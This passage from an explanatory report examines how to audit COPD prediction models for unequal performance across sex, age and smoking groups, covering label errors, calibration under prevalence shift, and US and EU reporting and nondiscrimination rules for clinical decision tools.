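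Because the model's label uses the fixed 0.70 cutoff, some of the older "cases" the model finds would be normal under the lower limit of normal. An audit that used the lower limit of normal as the label might therefore give different results for which ages the model serves well.

### When a sound model gives unequal results

A performance gap between groups doesn't prove that a model is faulty. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even models that predict as well as their inputs allow usually perform differently across groups, because the groups contain different mixes of easy and hard cases. If such a model takes group membership into account, it will be calibrated in every group, but equal performance on other measures isn't guaranteed.

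Suppose a model misclassifies 30% of people with a borderline FEV1/FVC ratio and 5% of everyone else, whatever their sex. If 40% of the men and 20% of the women are borderline, its error rate is 15% in men and 10% in women. Pfohl and colleagues propose a controlled comparison, in which the auditor reweights the whole population to have the same mix of ratios as the men, then compares its error rate with the men's. Here both rates are 15%, so the mix explains the whole gap. In their test on American census data, the mix of inputs explained more of the gap between racial and ethnic groups in predicting income than in predicting public health insurance.

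A poor model that makes the same mistakes in both sexes would also pass, because reweighting doesn't distinguish hard cases from those a better model would have got right. I would therefore use reweighting to explain a gap after reporting the ordinary results, not to replace them.

### What the audit cannot find

Every measure so far relies on the recorded outcome being correct. Suppose 60 of the 1,000 women have COPD but doctors recorded only 30 of the cases, and the model flags recorded and unrecorded cases equally often.

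| Measure in women | Against the records | Against the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 30 | 60 |
| Observed/expected ratio | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| Sensitivity | 70% | 70% |
| Positive predictive value | 30% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 3% |

The audit would report that the model overestimates women's risk by a third, when it actually underestimates that risk by a third. A developer who adjusted the predictions to match the audit would make them worse.

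Label errors of this kind threaten the X-ray study less, because it compared its model with a measured ratio. But its patients are people whom doctors sent for spirometry, and DeepSpiro's are volunteers. According to Pfohl and colleagues, a well-fitted model can remain accurate when selection depends only on its inputs, such as age and sex. Selection that also depends on the disease distorts the results in ways that researchers can't detect from the selected patients alone. If doctors order spirometry for women only once they are very ill, a model could look well calibrated in tested women but be badly wrong for the rest.

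Where the labels are doubtful, Matos and colleagues suggest comparing how often the model flags each group among patients who are alike on legitimate clinical factors. In spirometry these could be the FEV1/FVC ratio, symptoms and age. If a model flags far fewer women than men with the same ratio and symptoms, someone should find out why, even if the model's predictions match the labels.

### Other hospitals and later years

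DeepSpiro's developers split UK Biobank at random, so the training and test participants came from the same pool of volunteers, testing centres and record systems. The X-ray team split the patients of one hospital network. Neither test measures how well the model performs elsewhere. According to the review *Prediction of Acute Kidney Injury in Oncology*, calibration may get much worse when disease frequency, treatment or patient mix differs between institutions.

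A difference in prevalence can cause large errors in predicted risk. Suppose a model calibrated where 5.5% of people have COPD is used in a clinic where 20% do. If the breathing curves of people with and without the disease look the same in both places, a patient with a predicted risk of 10% has an actual risk of 32%. The AUROC wouldn't change. In Van Calster and colleagues' example, a model for ovarian tumours had an AUROC of 0.91 in 894 new patients, yet 23% more of them had cancer than it predicted.

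Recalibration on local data can correct the level and spread of the predicted risks, but not how the model ranks people. It may have to be done separately for each group, because a new site can differ from the training population in only one group. For example, a region where many women cook over wood fires would have more COPD among women who never smoked, and a model trained on British volunteers would underestimate the risk for these women especially.

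Performance can also drift after a model goes into use. Matos and colleagues describe a study that followed models for predicting complications after surgery at American veterans' hospitals for ten years after training. The pneumonia model's accuracy fell more for Black patients than for white patients, which widened the gap between them.

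## What reporting standards and law require

A hospital that can't check a model separately for each patient group depends on what the developer discloses. Researchers have written guidelines for such disclosure, but these are voluntary unless a journal or funder enforces them. American law requires the hospital to look for discrimination. A separate federal rule requires some software developers to disclose which patient characteristics their tools use, but that requirement ends on 28 December 2026.

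### Guidelines for papers and datasets

TRIPOD+AI (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is a 27-item checklist for papers on clinical prediction models, from simple regressions to neural networks. Under the checklist, authors should define every predictor and explain how and when they measured it. They should report performance with confidence intervals for key patient groups, describe what they did about fairness and why, and state whether they assessed the outcome in the same way across sociodemographic groups.

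The item on outcomes matters most for COPD, because a team that takes its labels from medical records would have to consider whether doctors look for the disease as readily in women as in men. The checklist gives sociodemographic groups as its example of key groups, so authors have more discretion over whether to report results by smoking status or height. It sets a standard for reporting rather than quality, so a paper could follow all 27 items and describe a model that works badly for women.

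PROBAST+AI (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is for people judging a study after publication. It has 16 questions about how a team developed a model and 18 about how it tested the model, covering participants and data sources, predictors, outcome and analysis. Reviewers consider, among other things, whether the team defined and measured the predictors in a similar way for everyone. This helps them catch a study that measured some patients' height and asked others for theirs. They are less likely to notice when men and women under-report smoking to different degrees, as in the Georgian survey, because everyone there answered the same question.

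An international group led by Alderman and colleagues wrote the 29 STANDING Together recommendations, 18 for people who document health datasets and 11 for people who use them. A dataset's documentation should describe which groups it includes, how staff recorded group membership, and who is missing and why. Developers should decide in advance which groups a model might put at a disadvantage, then compare its performance across those groups. For a model trained on UK Biobank, following the recommendations would mean reporting who volunteered and whom the data cleaning removed.

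### How often developers report results by group

Published studies fall well short of these guidelines. *Reporting of demographic data and representativeness in machine learning models using electronic health records* (Bozkurt et al., 2020) reviewed 164 studies and found that 64% did not report race or ethnicity, 24% did not report sex and 21% did not report age. These figures concern how studies described their patients, and a study that does not report its patients' sex can hardly give results by sex.

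Reporting is no better for devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorized. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan and colleagues, 2024) examined documents for 692 of these devices. Only 3.6% of the documents gave the race or ethnicity of the people studied, and 81.6% omitted their age. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker and colleagues, 2025) examined 903 devices. Fewer than a third of the clinical evaluations gave data by sex, and about a quarter addressed age groups.

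Both device reviews relied on public documents, so they may have missed analyses that a manufacturer sent to the FDA but never published. Such analyses would reassure the regulator, but a hospital choosing between two products sees only the public documents.

### The American rule on clinical tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, bans discrimination on the basis of race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule that applies the ban to clinical tools. The text, in eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), is section 92.210 of title 45 of the federal code, and it has three parts:

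- **Prohibition.** A hospital must not discriminate on any of the six grounds through its use of "patient care decision support tools".
- **Identification.** It has an ongoing duty to make reasonable efforts to find the tools it uses whose inputs measure any of the six.
- **Mitigation.** For each tool it finds, it must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from using that tool.

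The second and third duties took effect on 1 May 2025, 300 days after 5 July 2024. The definition of a tool covers anything that supports a clinical decision, "automated or non-automated", so it includes the GAP index worked out on paper, the reference equation inside a spirometer and a neural network that reads the breathing curve.

The rule doesn't ban sex or age as an input, and it doesn't prescribe a fairness measure, a minimum accuracy or a form of record. Two hospitals could therefore make quite different efforts and both call them reasonable. The rule leaves some extra room for using age because it incorporates the standards of the Age Discrimination Act of 1975, which lets a program take age into account where its normal operation requires that. Comparing a 75-year-old's lungs with those of other 75-year-olds seems to meet that standard easily.

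The duty applies to whoever receives the federal money, usually the hospital rather than the software company. The HHS Office for Civil Rights can require a hospital to remedy discrimination and can start proceedings to cut off funds. The rule excludes employment practices, so it probably doesn't apply to a fire department that rejects an applicant over a spirometry result, although other laws might.

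On 22 October 2025, in *Tennessee v. Kennedy*, a federal court in Mississippi vacated several provisions of the 2024 rule to the extent that they extended sex discrimination to gender identity. Section 92.210 was not among them. In a June 2026 notice in the Federal Register (2026), HHS confirmed that the provisions that were not vacated remain in force and that it will not enforce the vacated ones.

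After the ruling, a clinic's choice of spirometry equation for a transgender patient is no longer a question of gender-identity discrimination under this federal rule, though it may still be one under state law. The eCFR still showed the vacated wording in July 2026.

### What software developers must disclose until 28 December

Since January 2025, developers of certified health record software have had to disclose the inputs of the predictive tools they supply as part of their products, because hospitals can't identify those inputs on their own. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the part of HHS that runs the certification program, created the requirement. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software for some Medicare programs. In ONC's 2021 survey data, cited in the Federal Register, 96% of hospitals and 78% of physicians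 had a certified system.

*Decision support interventions* (2024), ONC's guide to the criterion, lists the 31 "source attributes" that users must be able to see. They include whether the tool uses any of nine kinds of patient data as inputs, how well the training data represent patients on those characteristics, and how valid and fair the tool was in testing. Developers must also analyze the tool's risks, including risks to fairness, and act to reduce them.

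The nine kinds of data are race, ethnicity, language, sexual orientation, gender identity, sex, date of birth, social determinants of health and health status assessments. The federal data standard lists smoking status under health status assessments (*USCDI Version 3 October 2022 Errata*, 2022). It lists body height under vital signs (*USCDI Export for the Public*), which are not among the nine. A developer must therefore disclose that a COPD model uses smoking status, but not that it uses height.

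| Input | A protected ground under Section 1557? | On ONC's list of nine? |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Yes | Yes, as date of birth |
| Sex | Yes | Yes |
| Height | No | No |
| Smoking status | No | Yes, as a health status assessment |

Another weakness of the list is that the software may indicate that no information is available for 11 of the 31 attributes. These include everything on external validation and on the tool's fairness in outside data and the hospital's own data. The exceptions don't cover results from the developer's own test data, but ONC's text doesn't define a measure of fairness. Separate AUROCs for men and women might therefore be enough, although AUROC doesn't measure calibration.

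In December 2025, ONC proposed removing 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria and dropping the required source attributes, which it calls an AI "model card". The law firm Reed Smith reported that ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the cards to a nutrition label in a February letter about the proposal.

ONC published the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), usually called HTI-5, on 28 October. It removes only 14 criteria, but it still ends the requirements for model cards and risk management. *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, Congress's audit office, gives the effective date as 28 December 2026, so the old requirements still apply in early December.

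Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarizes ONC's reasons for the change: clinicians rarely opened the cards, compliance costs discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the nondiscrimination rule. HHS expects HTI-5 as a whole to save $1.55 billion. A large majority of public commenters opposed removing the cards, and some pointed out that the main readers were hospital committees that buy and oversee software, rather than bedside doctors.

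The commenters have the stronger argument. In *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024), ONC itself told doctors that the disclosures could help them comply with the nondiscrimination rule. Relying on that rule while removing the information makes it harder for hospitals to meet their duty. The loss is limited, though, because developers could leave the most useful entries blank and tools from other suppliers were never covered.

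### The FDA and the breathing curve

Whether the FDA regulates a COPD model depends partly on the model's inputs. Federal law exempts some decision support software from device regulation if a health professional can review the basis for its recommendations. Software that analyzes a pattern or signal from a measuring instrument doesn't qualify. A neural network that takes in the whole spirogram is therefore probably a medical device, while a simple score that a doctor calculates from FEV1, age and smoking status may not be.

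In January 2025, the FDA published the draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. It recommends that manufacturers show how well their data represent the intended patients and report performance by subgroups such as sex, age, race and ethnicity. It also includes an example model card. FDA guidance, whether draft or final, does not bind manufacturers, but a reviewer can ask for a missing analysis before clearing a device.

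### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 imposes broader duties, but they apply later. It treats an AI system as "high-risk" if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess before sale. European device law usually requires this assessment for software that informs diagnosis or treatment.

Developers of high-risk systems must use data that are sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system will be used. They must examine the data for biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. Where appropriate, the instructions for use must give the system's performance for specific groups. Hospitals must follow those instructions and monitor the system.

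The Act covers bias that affects health, whether or not the affected group is legally protected. If a COPD model misses disease in people who never smoked, the developer must address that as a safety problem. Under the American rule, never-smokers are not a protected group, so the hospital would have to show that the failure affects women or another protected group.

The Act as adopted applies these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving the date to August 2028, and a month later it proposed changes to device law under which most of the Act's high-risk requirements would no longer apply directly to medical devices. A hospital writing a contract around these dates should check the current consolidated text first.

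### When height or smoking stands in for sex

As the example of missed diagnoses showed, height can stand in for sex in a model that has no field for sex. The American rule's duty to identify tools depends on whether their inputs "measure" a protected characteristic, and height does not directly measure sex. A hospital could reasonably read the rule as not requiring it to list such a model.

The general prohibition isn't limited to particular inputs, so it could still apply. But it bans discrimination "on the basis of" sex, and section 92.210 leaves unclear whether an unintended effect of height counts as such discrimination. Deleting the sex field might therefore take a tool off the hospital's list without removing the harm.

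This gap closes when the same model also uses age or sex. Once a tool is on the list, the hospital must address the risk of discrimination from the tool's use, not only from the input that put it there. That duty also covers the effects on women of using height and smoking status as inputs.

The rule also covers disability, which it defines as an impairment that substantially limits a major life activity. Severe COPD can meet that definition because breathing is a major life activity, so FEV1 might count as an input that measures disability. A COPD model should still use FEV1, but a cautious hospital would list the tool for this reason too.

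### One hospital, one COPD model

If an American hospital's records system includes a model that estimates the chance of COPD from the breathing curve, age, sex, height and smoking status, the hospital should already have the model on its list of tools, because it uses age and sex. Replacing sex with a finer measure of height would not change this, because the model would still use age.

The hospital should save the model's source attributes before 28 December and note which entries are blank, because the developer may stop providing them after that date. The hospital will then have only what its contract guarantees. Nonalgorithmic suggests writing the 31 attributes into the purchase agreement and requiring them again with every update. A spirometry clinic should add height to that list, along with how staff measure it and which reference equation turns it into an expected value.

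If the hospital built the model itself or bought it from a separate company, the federal disclosure requirement never applied. The hospital must still comply with the nondiscrimination rule, and it has to get the information about the model another way.

The rule gives least help on the duty to mitigate. The checks by group in the previous section are a sensible reading of "reasonable efforts", starting with calibration in women who never smoked. For the reasons given earlier, it would be better to compare the model's flags with measured FEV1/FVC ratios than with past diagnoses. If the hospital finds that the model underestimates risk in these women, it could recalibrate the model for them, or lower the threshold for all patients and accept more false alarms. It could also lower the threshold for women alone, but that would treat men and women with the same predicted risk differently, and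 the hospital would need to justify it with evidence that the women's true risk is higher. A dated record of the problem, the options and the reason for the decision would be the hospital's best evidence if the Office for Civil Rights asked what efforts it had made.
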